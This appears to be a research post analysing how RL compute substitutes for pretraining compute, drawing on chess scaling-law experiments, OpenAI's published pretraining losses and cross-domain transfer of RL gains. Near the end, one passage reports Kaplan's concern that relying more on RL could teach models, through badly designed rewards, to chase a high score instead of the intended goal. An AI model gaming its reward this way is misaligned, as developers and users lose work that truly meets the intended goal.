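Most of these language-model experiments start from a base model that someone else pretrained, so they measure the returns to RL compute but not to pretraining compute. Khatri and colleagues leave scaling laws that span pretraining compute, model size and RL data to future work.

The difference in scale also limits these studies. Their longest run used about as many chip-hours as DeepSeek's R1-Zero, on newer chips and a much smaller model. The 200,000 chips that xAI used for Grok 4 would provide that many chip-hours in half an hour. A frontier developer also has many more problems to train on, of many more kinds, so we can't assume that its gains would level off at the same point.

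In open studies, the gain per tenfold increase in RL compute ranges from about 5 points, for a 7B model trained with plain GRPO, to perhaps 45 at the steepest point of ScaleRL. OpenAI's 15 to 16 points fall inside that range. The studies give good reason to think that a better method can steepen an RL curve over roughly a tenfold increase in compute, but they don't show that the steeper slope lasts. To measure an exchange rate between RL and pretraining compute, researchers need base models that differ only in their pretraining, each trained over the same range of RL compute.

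## What happens when pretraining and reinforcement learning are varied in the same experiment?

Shen and colleagues used chess because pretraining many ordinary language models to compare them under the same RL would be very expensive. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out chess reasoning, and then ran RL on chess puzzles. Their main results come from 36 base models in four sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters), pretrained on different amounts of data.

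### From games to puzzles

The models are pretrained on 54 billion tokens of moves from fast chess games that people played on Lichess in 2022. They have a vocabulary of only 81 tokens and learn to predict the next move much as a language model learns to predict the next word. The pretraining data exclude any game that passed through a position in the later puzzles, so no model could have memorised an answer.

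The fine-tuning examples had to teach the models to think before moving. A pretrained 200-million-parameter model generated eight first moves for each of 33,000 puzzles and played out several continuations of each move, typically about five moves long. These lines, written one after another, formed the chain of thought. Stockfish, a strong chess program, chose the best line as the answer. The RL stage used 62,300 puzzles, 70% of them from the two easiest of five difficulty levels.

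Shen and colleagues ran the main test on 554 puzzles from the third and fourth levels, which were hard enough that no model came close to solving them all. They kept the fine-tuning and RL recipes the same for every base model, so differences in the final scores should come mostly from pretraining.

### The joint law

The 36 runs fit a formula with two terms:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

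R is the pass@1 score after RL, L is the pretraining loss on unseen games, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens and C_RL is the RL compute in FLOP. C_ref is a fixed reference amount, which Shen and colleagues set at 10²⁰ FLOP. When C_RL equals C_ref the second term is zero, so f(L) is the score that a model with loss L reaches after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL. The function g is the RL slope. The two functions are

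f(L) = 0.0314 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85 L)

g(N, T) = a + b × log₁₀ T + c × log₁₀ N

Pretraining loss predicts the score after RL very well. Across the 36 models, the rank correlation between the two is −0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL and −0.99 at 10²⁰, where −1 would mean that a model with lower loss always scored higher. Loss accounts for 98% of the variation in the score at the reference point, but only 70% after fine-tuning alone, before any RL.

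The RL slope depends mainly on how many tokens the model was pretrained on (T), and its correlation with log₁₀ T is 0.84. Shen and colleagues refitted the law four times, leaving out one model size each time. In those fits, ten times as many pretraining tokens raised the slope by 1.6 to 1.9 points per decade, and ten times as many parameters raised it by 0.4 to 1.4.

The near-perfect correlation at 10²⁰ FLOP partly reflects extrapolation. Pre2Post-Chess-RL's *Chess RL Models*, the page for the released models, lists at most 5,000 RL steps for the 20M models, or no more than about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by the count given earlier. Their scores at 10²⁰ FLOP therefore come from extending a straight line to at least fifteen times the compute in the data. Only the largest models came close to 10²⁰ FLOP.

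Leaving out one run at a time and predicting its curve from the others is a better test. The typical error was 1.0 point when the formula used the model's measured loss, and 1.9 points when the loss itself had to be predicted from N and T. The formula predicted scores at the reference point better than slopes, with correlations between predicted and actual values of 0.97 and 0.89. For the median run, the version with predicted loss fit the curve worse than a horizontal line at the run's average score. Shen and colleagues point out that some curves are almost flat, which makes this measure unstable, and that the errors are small in absolute terms. But the exchange rate depends on the slope, which the formula predicts less well.

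### Does pretraining raise the return to RL?

The formula in the first section, m = k^(b_pt / b_RL), treats b_RL as a constant, but under this law b_RL rises with pretraining. Doubling pretraining compute therefore changes how much RL compute can substitute for the next doubling, so no single exchange rate holds for all budgets.

Shen and colleagues also fitted f with the reference point at 10¹⁹ FLOP, which gives 0.0257 + 157.5 × e^(−13.57 L). Subtracting one fit from the other shows how much the last tenfold increase in RL compute adds at each level of loss.

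| Pretraining loss | Score after 10¹⁹ FLOP of RL | Score after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL | Gain | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 7.2% | 9.0% | 1.8 points | 1.28 |
| 0.55 | 11.6% | 14.2% | 2.6 points | 1.26 |
| 0.50 | 20.4% | 24.2% | 3.8 points | 1.25 |

The gain in points doubles as the loss falls from 0.60 to 0.50, but the last column barely changes. That column measures progress by the odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and on that measure ten times as much RL helps a weak base model about as much as a strong one.

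All of these scores lie on the lower part of an S-curve, which gets steeper as the score rises. A better-pretrained model starts higher on the curve, so it would gain more points from the same RL even if pretraining did not make RL more effective. Some of the steepening that the law attributes to pretraining data may therefore come from measuring progress in percentage points.

Some evidence also suggests that pretraining limits what RL can achieve. Only the 20M models were trained long enough to approach a plateau, and S-curves fitted to ten of them gave ceilings between 12% and 47%. Models with lower pretraining loss had higher ceilings, and loss accounted for 90% of the variation in ceilings. If these ceilings are right, no amount of RL can get a 20M model with little pretraining to 40%, but the same model can reach it with more pretraining.

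### How much RL matches ten times the tokens

The published coefficients don't give an exact answer because Shen and colleagues leave out the constant a in the slope formula, two constants from the formula that predicts loss from model size and data, and the loss of each base model. But they report enough to estimate the answer for the 50M model.

Another page for the released models, pavelslab-nyu's *Chess SFT Models*, lists scores on a chess test after fine-tuning but before any RL. The table shows how the scores change with about ten times more pretraining tokens at each model size.

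| Model | Pretraining tokens | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20M | 5.3 billion → 53 billion | 7.0% → 10.6% | 37.3% → 49.8% |
| 50M | 2.3 billion → 23 billion | 14.4% → 20.1% | 52.5% → 64.9% |
| 200M | 5.3 billion → 53 billion | 30.3% → 36.5% | 73.9% → 81.0% |
| 680M | 3.2 billion → 32 billion | 32.4% → 44.2% | 71.9% → 80.4% |

Shen and colleagues also fitted curves relating these scores to pretraining loss. Estimating loss from the scores with these curves gives about 0.55 for the 50M model with 2.3 billion tokens and 0.50 to 0.52 with 23 billion.

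The exponents of the pretraining law give a similar answer. In chess, loss follows

L = 0.412 + A / N^0.401 + B / T^0.679

No amount of pretraining reduces the loss below 0.412. If a model is the optimal size for its pretraining budget, the data term makes up 0.401 / (0.401 + 0.679), or 37%, of the loss above that floor. At a loss of 0.55, the loss above the floor is 0.138, so the data term is about 0.051. Pretraining the same model on ten times as many tokens divides the data term by 10^0.679, or 4.8, which lowers the loss by 0.04, to 0.51.

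The formula for f gives a score of about 21.8% after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL at a loss of 0.51, compared with 14.2% at a loss of 0.55, so the extra tokens add 7.6 points. At the original loss, each tenfold increase in RL adds 2.6 points. Matching the extra tokens would therefore take 7.6 / 2.6 = 2.9 tenfold increases, or about 800x as much RL.

The same calculation with the reference point at 10¹⁸ FLOP gives 5.7 points for the extra tokens and 2.2 orders of magnitude of RL, or about 170x. The multiple is smaller because the better-pretrained model improves faster with RL but has had less of it by this point. Small errors in the loss change the multiple a lot. Estimating the loss from the pass@1 or pass@16 scores instead of from the exponents gives multiples from 100x to about 1,500x, and the range for the 20M model is even wider, from 30x to 2,000x.

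If we measure progress in odds instead of points, the two estimates fall to 170x and 100x, which are much closer together, as we would expect if part of the apparent interaction between pretraining and RL comes from the shape of the scale. Even 170x would put the 50M model at about 30 times the compute of its longest RL run, far outside the measured range.

The 50M model's ratio of slopes is thus between about 2 and 3. Ord's ratio for OpenAI's models is 3, which would make 1,000x as much RL worth 10x as much pretraining. The two estimates are similar, but this adds little support to Ord's figure, because the chess models solve only a tenth to a quarter of the puzzles and gain 2 to 4 points for each 10x increase in RL, compared with about 15 on OpenAI's charts.

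### The best share of compute for RL

The runs also show how to divide a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and RL. For the 20M model, the best share for RL ranged from 5% to 32%. The low values were for small amounts of total compute, where extra pretraining helped more.

Shen and colleagues used the law to score models they had not trained. They considered 13 sizes from 20 million to 2 billion parameters, 260 budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOP, and about 400 ways of dividing each budget. The best RL share was about 20% at the budget where a 50M model first became the best choice, and about 28% where a 680M model did. The best number of pretraining tokens was close to what the standard pretraining rule recommends for the same pretraining compute, so a developer in this setting would not need an unusual base model to prepare for RL.

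These shares give another estimate of the ratio of slopes. At the best division the marginal exchange rate is 1, so

b_pt / b_RL = C_pt / C_RL = (1 − RL share) / RL share

An RL share of 20% implies a ratio of 4, and 28% implies 2.6. For the 20M model, the range of 5% to 32% implies ratios from 19 down to 2.1. These ratios apply to the next small increase in tokens. The return to extra data falls over a tenfold increase at fixed model size, which is why the 50M model's ratio was between 2 and 3 above.

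The score changes little near the best split between pretraining and RL, so the shares don't determine the ratio precisely. With an RL slope of 2.6 points per decade and a ratio of 4, a developer who used 10% of compute on RL instead of 20% would lose only about a quarter of a point. Shen and colleagues found that a wide range of shares came within half a point of the best score. But the whole range moved upward as the budget grew, so the trend towards more RL is more certain than any particular percentage.

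### One attempt or sixteen

These results are for pass@1. The case for RL is weaker with 16 attempts per puzzle, because RL improved pass@16 only slightly in the larger models. To find out why, Shen and colleagues examined how RL changed the probability that a model gave to each legal move.

On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of a correct move that the model already ranked first. On harder puzzles, it sometimes raised the probability of a correct move that the fine-tuned model had put below 5%, but it also sometimes raised the probability of a wrong move that was already likely. In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave a wrong move a probability of about 95%. After 750 RL steps, the correct move was the most likely, but another wrong move still had a substantial probability.

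Overall, RL concentrated the model's choices. In a 50M model, the entropy of its choice of move, which measures how widely it spreads its probability, fell from 1.37 to 0.71. A model with less varied choices tends to repeat itself over 16 attempts, so if it gets a puzzle wrong once, it is more likely to get it wrong every time. Pretraining had a more even effect, with ten times more tokens raising pass@16 by 7 to 13 points at every size in the table of fine-tuned models.

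If extra RL leaves pass@16 unchanged, no amount of RL compute can substitute for pretraining compute on that measure. This matters most to someone who can run a model many times and easily check the answers, for example by running tests on code. Someone who reads a single answer cares about pass@1, which RL improves much more.

The chains of thought show a similar limit. During RL the models considered more and better alternative moves, but they didn't look further ahead and still rarely found continuations of more than five moves. The slope for RL may therefore be shallower on puzzles that need a long calculation than on the average puzzle.

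### The same pattern in a mathematics model

To see whether the law applies to text, Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from a collection of mathematical web pages. They saved 14 versions along the way, from 10 billion tokens to 200 billion, and finished each with a short extra stage of pretraining. They then gave every version the same fine-tuning on about 860,000 worked solutions, followed by RL on 24,900 mathematics problems.

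The pattern matched the chess result. Versions with more pretraining scored higher after RL and improved faster during it, with the RL slope rising almost in proportion to log₁₀ T. Pretraining loss again predicted the scores, most closely at high RL compute. This makes it less likely that the chess result is peculiar to a game with 81 tokens.

The experiment is small. It used only one model size, so it can't show how the RL slope depends on the number of parameters. The amount of pretraining data varied only by a factor of 20, from 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. The RL runs had up to 3,000 steps of 1,024 rollouts, each with at most 4,096 tokens including the problem. That is at most about 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is roughly the pretraining compute of the 10-billion-token version but only about 8% of that of the 200-billion-token version. The experiment therefore didn't test the best base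 models with RL compute close to their pretraining compute, the case that now matters to frontier developers.

Most of the pretraining text was also about mathematics, and so was the test. Pretraining on a general mixture of text would probably raise a mathematics score less per token, which would make RL look better relative to pretraining. Chess has the same overlap, since the games and the puzzles exercise the same skill.

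### How far the law extends

Shen and colleagues describe their fitted exponents as showing the structure of the link between pretraining and RL, "not as quantitative predictions for language models". Chess has exact rules for checking an answer, and reasoning about it doesn't depend on world knowledge or fluent writing.

Model size is the largest gap between the chess experiments and frontier models. When the law was fitted without the models of one size and then tested on them, the error was 1.3 to 1.7 points for the three smaller sizes and 4.8 points for the 680M models, which are just over three times the size of the largest models left in that fit. The 4.8-point error is larger than the gain from ten times more RL in any row of the table of losses. A frontier model may be more than a hundred times larger than the 680M models. DeepSeek's R1-Zero also used at least 50 times as much RL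 compute as the most used in the chess experiments.

By the rule for the best model size, the budget at which a 680M model is best is about 60 times the budget at which a 50M model is best, so the best RL share rises by 4 or 5 percentage points per tenfold increase in budget. Nothing in the experiment shows that this pace continues at larger budgets, and it can't continue indefinitely because the share can't exceed 100%. If it did continue for five or six more tenfold increases, to the scale of a frontier run, the best share would be around half.

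The law already fails on the easiest puzzles, within the range the data cover. There, the 200M and 680M models quickly approached their maximum scores, and their measured RL slopes were lower than those of weaker models, so more pretraining appears to reduce the return to RL. Shen and colleagues treat this as a distortion from saturation, and the S-curve supports that explanation, but frontier benchmarks saturate too. An analyst who measured slopes on a test that the better models had nearly mastered would draw the opposite conclusion about how pretraining and RL interact.

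The original runs may also overstate how much the smaller models lag behind, because of a mistake in the fine-tuning stage. Chains of thought made the texts longer than those in pretraining, but the runs left out a planned adjustment that helps a model handle unfamiliar positions in a long text. Adding it improved the scores after fine-tuning, especially for the smaller models.

Pretraining compute reduces loss more in chess than in language. The exponent on data is 0.68 in chess, more than twice the usual value for language. If model size and data grow together in the best proportions, ten times more pretraining compute removes about 44% of the reducible loss in chess and about 30% in language. This difference by itself would make the exchange rate more favourable to RL for language models. However, the chess fits don't show how much a given drop in loss improves a language model's scores.

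### Other experiments that vary both stages

Earlier experiments varied the amounts of pretraining, further pretraining on specialised text, fine-tuning and RL, and found that the gains from the later stages level off as pretraining and RL compute increase. Shen and colleagues argue that their law explains this because the score after RL follows the pretraining loss, and so shows the same diminishing returns as pretraining. The levelling off need not mean that the two stages work against each other.

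It is less clear how early RL can usefully begin. In the chess experiments, RL gained little when it started from weakly pretrained models. But in a study of early versions of a language model, RL significantly improved scores on two mathematics tests after as few as 4 billion tokens of pretraining, often by about as much as the usual sequence of fine-tuning followed by RL. The gains were weaker on harder problems, where adding relevant text to the pretraining data worked better than making the model larger. The two findings are compatible if easy problems need little preparation. They also suggest that the pretraining slope depends on the choice of text as well as the amount, so a developer preparing for RL could improve the slope without using more compute.

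In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), small models learned to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. They trained on a mixture of long sequences that show the steps and short ones that don't. RL started at 12 different points, between 1,000 and 100,000 iterations into pretraining. When long sequences made up a tenth of the data and RL started after 20,000 iterations, models trained with every RL method solved new cases at most settings. Pretraining followed by RL also needed fewer examples than pretraining alone. When useful demonstrations are rare in the data, as in this task, matching the effect of a little RL with more pretraining may take far more compute.

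The fine-tuning between pretraining and RL can also change the result. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on different kinds of chess data and then ran RL. The strongest results came from training the model to name the best move directly, but its written reasoning then often didn't match the move it chose. Training on sequences of several moves gave similar scores, more consistent reasoning and more stable RL. Several measurements taken before RL predicted the scores after it, as pretraining loss does for Shen and colleagues. Shen and colleagues used one fine-tuning recipe throughout, so their RL slopes may be specific to that recipe.

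Some researchers have moved RL into pretraining itself, which makes the two compute budgets harder to separate. *RLP* (2025) reports that doing this with four rollouts raised a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score across mathematics and science tests from 34.0% to 41.4%. The method trained on only 170 million tokens of text, but with the rollouts included it used about as many FLOP as ordinary pretraining on 6 billion tokens, 35 times as many. A comparison at equal numbers of text tokens would therefore give RL far more compute than pretraining.

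## What does OpenAI's record of pretraining progress add?

The chess experiments varied pretraining and gave every model the same RL recipe. OpenAI did nearly the reverse for about a year and a half, scaling up RL while its pretraining hardly improved, judging by the losses that Pachocki published in November 2026. Comparing those losses with benchmark results shows how much a developer can gain without a better base model, but not how much RL compute the gain took.

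### Nearly three years of flat loss

OpenAI measures the loss on code from its internal codebase. In a discussion quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on that model, the GPT-4.5 team explained that OpenAI knows this code isn't public, so no model should have seen it in training. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.91 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 40% on (geometric) average, and 0.76 means about 47%.

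The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results on many benchmarks into one score, which gives a rough measure of what the finished models could do. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's in-house version of the index, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his reply to Pachocki.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | – |
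| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 125.8 (Epoch AI) |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 (Anthropic) |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 (Anthropic) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 (Anthropic) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 (Anthropic) |
| GPT-5.2 | close to GPT-4's | 152.0 or 153.8 (Epoch AI, two editions) |
| Model that began solving open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | – |

The two versions of the index agree to within about two points where they overlap, with Epoch AI putting o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1. The entry for GPT-5.2's loss is based on *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), in which Zvi Mowshowitz interprets OpenAI's chart as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The index rose by 26 to 28 points in the almost three years between those two models.

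### One base model under several names

A simple explanation for the flat stretch is that OpenAI kept reusing the same base model. Kourabi and Patel (2026) write in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, published by SemiAnalysis, that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from GPT-4o, and that for 18 months OpenAI's gains came only from post-training and more RL compute. The article dates from January 2026, so this claim can cover models only up to GPT-5.2. On Mowshowitz's reading, the loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

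The published losses fit this claim. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three digits, and o3's is only 0.002 lower. Equal losses don't prove a shared base, though, because GPT-4 is a different model and its loss is also within about 0.01 of GPT-4o's. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a compatible account, in which GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model.

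If the claim is right, much of the flat stretch shows a single pretraining run that OpenAI measured several times. The points are spread out in time because charts of the series plot each model by its release date.

Even a shared base may have changed. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI feeds data from its RL programmes back into "mid-training", a stage between pretraining and RL, and that this improves performance across the board. The usual exchange rate between RL and pretraining compute doesn't count mid-training compute on either side.

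### How much of the gain came after pretraining

GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher on Anthropic's index. At that rate, the fall in loss of about 0.008 from GPT-4 to o3 would add about 3 points. If GPT-5.2's loss was about the same as o3's, better pretraining accounts for roughly a tenth of its gain over GPT-4. GPT-4's loss is a rounded figure, but even the largest fall that the rounding allows would account for less than a fifth.

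The rest came from everything OpenAI did afterwards, including RL, longer chains of thought, tool use, mid-training and better training methods. We can't credit RL compute with all of it, especially since most of the gain in Ord's comparison of two Claude models came from longer thinking.

The loss data strengthen that comparison, which assumed that the newer model's base was no better than the older one's. IT之家 reports that Kaplan found almost no difference in pretraining loss between Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. Their index scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140, so the newest model's lead evidently did not come from better pretraining.

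Google achieved results similar to OpenAI's in a different way. Kourabi and Patel estimate that it used less than 5% as much compute on post-training Gemini 2.5 Pro as on pretraining it, and that its post-training compute for Gemini 3 was still small compared with other labs'. They credit Google with significant gains from larger pretraining runs. In late 2025, Epoch AI scored Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 and GPT-5.2 at 152.0, with overlapping margins of error.

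Two developers reached about the same score, one mostly through pretraining and the other mostly through RL. If we knew how much compute each added at each stage, we could calculate an exchange rate from this pair alone, but neither has published those numbers.

### Why the losses don't give an exchange rate

The table supports only a speculative estimate of how much RL compute matches a given increase in pretraining compute. If a whole GPT level stands for 100 times more pretraining compute, the half-step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 should stand for about 10 times. GPT-4.5 scored about 11 points above GPT-4. OpenAI used 10 times more RL compute for o3 than for o1, and the score rose by 4.4 points on Epoch AI's index or 6.5 on Anthropic's. By these figures, a tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds 1.7 to 2.5 times as many points as a tenfold increase in RL compute, so matching 10x more pretraining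 would take about 50x to 350x more RL.

Almost every step in this calculation is uncertain. GPT-4.5 came two years after GPT-4 and benefited from better methods as well as more compute, so comparing the two overstates the effect of pretraining compute. o3 thought for longer than o1 and could use tools, which inflates the apparent gain from RL. Epoch AI's margins of error for o1 and o3 allow a gap of 1.6 to 7.6 points between them, which alone would put the ratio anywhere from 1.5 to 7. GPT-4.5 also didn't receive the RL that o1 and o3 did, so the 11 points leave out whatever a stronger base model adds to later RL.

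Converting the losses directly into compute avoids the index, but the result depends on the lowest possible loss. This floor is above zero because no model can predict the code perfectly. Nobody knows its value, which is one of the weaknesses that Pachocki concedes. Under the usual scaling law for language models, ten times more pretraining compute removes about 30% of the loss above the floor. The table shows how much more compute would produce two of OpenAI's improvements under this law, for different assumed floors.

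| Assumed floor | GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 (0.91 to 0.876) | o3 to the mathematics model (0.902 to 0.76) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3x | 3x |
| 0.5 | 1.7x | 17x |
| 0.6 | 2.1x | 60x |
| 0.7 | 3.1x | 2,500x |

The last column runs from 3x to 2,500x, so we can't use the record to estimate how much pretraining compute the 2026 improvement was worth. The middle column shows that, with any floor in the table, GPT-4.5's loss fell by much less than the law predicts for the tenfold increase in compute that its name implies. OpenAI's pretraining may have been going badly, or the law may not hold for this code.

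These multiples also measure effective compute, in which a better algorithm counts as much as more chips. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less, although the industry's largest training runs had passed that level by early 2025. A developer can lower its loss substantially through efficiency, but the exchange rate concerns only compute.

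### The fall in 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the 13 models OpenAI had published, leaving out an unreleased internal one. The loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) takes the series as rare confirmation from a closed laboratory that pretraining still brings gains.

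OpenAI attributes the fall mostly to long-running investments in research and compute, and only a small part to AI systems automating the work, although Pachocki says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) adds a timeline. Greg Brockman of OpenAI described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that the pretraining behind GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later. The largest runs usually take three or four months, so OpenAI would have had time to fix its pretraining, apply the accumulated research and then scale up on chips it already had. gw considers this the leading explanation and criticises METR for not including it.

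The two accounts of 2024 and 2025 have different implications for the marginal exchange rate. If OpenAI left pretraining alone because RL gave more for each FLOP, the flat stretch is evidence that the marginal rate favoured RL while RL still used little compute. If gw is right that OpenAI tried to scale up pretraining for two years and failed, the company's use of compute shows only that its pretraining wasn't working, and is little evidence of what a successful run would have gained. gw calls the failure common knowledge but links to Kourabi and Patel's article for it, so the two sources aren't independent.

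The return to pretraining in 2026 is just as ambiguous. A developer could go back to pretraining because its RL spending had caught up, which would make the next FLOP of pretraining more attractive under the marginal rate formula, or because it had just repaired its pretraining.

### Could the shape be an artefact?

According to Mowshowitz, Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, and notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of held-out data. Because every model predicts the same code, a small sample affects the differences between models less than the absolute level of loss. The sample could still be unrepresentative of what pretraining improves.

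A more specific worry is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Loss is an average per token, so a tokenizer that splits the same code into fewer, longer tokens raises the loss even if the model predicts the code equally well. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would correspond to about 0.958 on the new scale. GPT-4o would then have improved on GPT-4 by about 0.054 instead of 0.006, and a good part of the flat stretch would disappear.

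Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, reported a loss of 0.819 for the MAI-2 Base model, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base. The two losses are comparable only because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use OpenAI's test code. Suleyman suggests that laboratories may need to report the loss per byte of text instead, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

Testing only on code could also exaggerate the fall in loss in 2026. Pachocki acknowledges that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on. If OpenAI put more code into its recent pretraining data, the loss on its codebase would fall faster than the loss on ordinary text. OpenAI published no matching series for general text to check this against.

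If GPT-4o, o1 and o3 share a base model, they also share a tokenizer and pretraining data, so none of these effects changes the comparison between them. Anthropic's version of the index rose by 22 points across the three models. The case for large gains after pretraining therefore depends more on whether they share a base model than on the exact shape of OpenAI's curve.

### Does RL create abilities or draw them out?

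Pachocki writes that pretraining creates a model's abilities and that later stages, including RL, draw them out. He does not take the flat stretch as a reason to rank RL above pretraining. He says OpenAI built reasoning models because GPT-4 could already make productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning. He also reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when upgrading to a model with a loss of about 0.76 suddenly produced groundbreaking results.

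Kourabi and Patel draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same models, calling OpenAI's ability to keep up on an old base model an "existence proof of the efficacy of post-training". Mowshowitz likewise credits almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, apart from GPT-4.5, to post-training and the move to reasoning models. He also doubts that the lower loss caused the leap in mathematics, since nearly everything about the models was improving at once. Pachocki himself says nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss.

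Both sides can explain why o3 outscored GPT-4.5 despite o3's higher loss. Pachocki can say that GPT-4.5 had more latent ability but never received the RL to bring it out. But he could say this about any model with a low loss and a disappointing score. His view becomes testable when it predicts that the same RL will take a better-pretrained model further. The chess experiments found this, but OpenAI has published no such comparison for its own models.

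The two views do lead to different exchange rates in the long run. If RL only draws out what the model learned in pretraining, the gains from a fixed base model must eventually run out, and after that no amount of RL will match more pretraining. There is weak evidence of this in OpenAI's models built on GPT-4o. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI gained 4.4 points in the four months between o1 and o3, and 5 to 7 points in the eight months between o3 and GPT-5.2. But the scores come from different editions of the index, and RL compute can't have kept growing tenfold every four months, so a slowdown doesn't show that the gains from the base model had run out.

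How well RL substitutes for pretraining also matters for Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan objects that such a limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. Kaplan also objects that it might push developers to rely more on RL, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of the intended goal. The better RL substitutes for pretraining once RL uses a lot of compute, the further developers could get around the limit this way.

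## How does narrow transfer change the exchange rate?

How well RL substitutes for pretraining also depends on which tasks are used to compare them. Ord's slopes come from AIME, and developers used similar mathematics problems for RL from the start. More pretraining tends to improve performance on many kinds of task, because the text covers many subjects, while RL may mainly improve performance on the kinds of task the model practised. If little of the gain from RL transfers, a rate measured on AIME overstates how well RL substitutes for pretraining in improving general ability.

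### From a gain in one domain to a gain on average

Suppose a developer cares equally about ten domains, such as mathematics, coding, law and customer service, but applies RL only in mathematics. RL raises the mathematics score by g points, and each of the other nine domains gains a tenth as much. The average then rises by

(g + 9 × 0.1g) / 10 = 0.19g

In general, with n domains and a transferred fraction t, the average rises by s × g, where

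s = (1 + (n − 1) × t) / n

The RL slope on the average is therefore s × b_RL, and the proportional exchange rate becomes

m = k^(b_pt / (s × b_RL))

Weak transfer multiplies the exponent by 1/s. When s is 0.19, the developer needs 5.3 times as many tenfold increases in RL compute in mathematics to match a gain that pretraining spreads over all ten domains. The table assumes that a tenfold increase in RL compute adds as many points in the trained domain as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds in each domain.

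| Fraction of the gain that transfers | Average gain ÷ gain in the trained domain | Decades of RL per decade of pretraining | RL increase that matches 10x pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10x |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.8 | 66x |
| 0.25 | 0.325 | 3.1 | 1,200x |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 5.3 | 180,000x |
| 0 | 0.1 | 10 | 10,000,000,000x |

No developer would follow the lower rows, because training in the other domains too takes much less compute. At a transfer of 0.1, the mathematics score would have to rise by 53 points to raise the average by 10, and it would probably reach its ceiling first. Suppose the developer has used 100 units of RL compute on mathematics, which gained 20 points, and another tenfold increase would add 10 more. That increase takes 900 units and raises the average by 1.9 points. Dividing the same 900 units equally among the other nine domains would raise the average by 18 points,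 before counting any transfer, if each domain responds as mathematics did.

Once the developer trains in all ten domains, a tenfold increase in total RL compute gives each domain ten times as much, and the average rises by the full 10 points. Reaching any given level of skill takes ten times as much compute as it would for one domain, but this constant factor shifts the RL curve without flattening it. Weak transfer therefore worsens the proportional rate only where a developer cares about domains in which it can't train, or hasn't.

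### Mathematics training, tested elsewhere

Tan and colleagues trained their models only on mathematics but also tested them on other subjects. On four other sets of mathematics problems, from school word problems to AIME, the error rate generally fell during training. It stayed nearly flat on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, and on 200 science questions. On 200 logic-grid puzzles, which ask who lives in which house from a list of clues, some of the larger models got worse, most clearly the 14B ones. Chance can move a score on 200 questions by several points, so the flat curves don't rule out a transfer of a tenth.

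Cheng and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics alone and fitted slopes on several tests. Converted to points per tenfold increase in GPU-hours, the slope was 13 on the 2024 AIME, not far below the 15 to 16 on OpenAI's charts. It was 10.5 on ACPBench, a planning test, but only 3 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. So RL on mathematics raised planning scores about four-fifths as fast as AIME scores, and programming scores less than a quarter as fast. The fits for planning and programming were also looser and predicted results later in training less reliably.

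They also published scores on 18 tests before and after 200 steps of RL. The table groups the tests and gives the average change in points for Qwen and for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model they trained on the same problems.

| Tests | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (4 tests) | +12.1 | +2.2 |
| Coding (3) | +2.8 | +0.4 |
| Knowledge and planning (5) | +2.7 | −0.4 |
| General abilities (6) | +4.3 | +2.1 |
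| General abilities without CoQA (5) | −3.2 | −2.7 |

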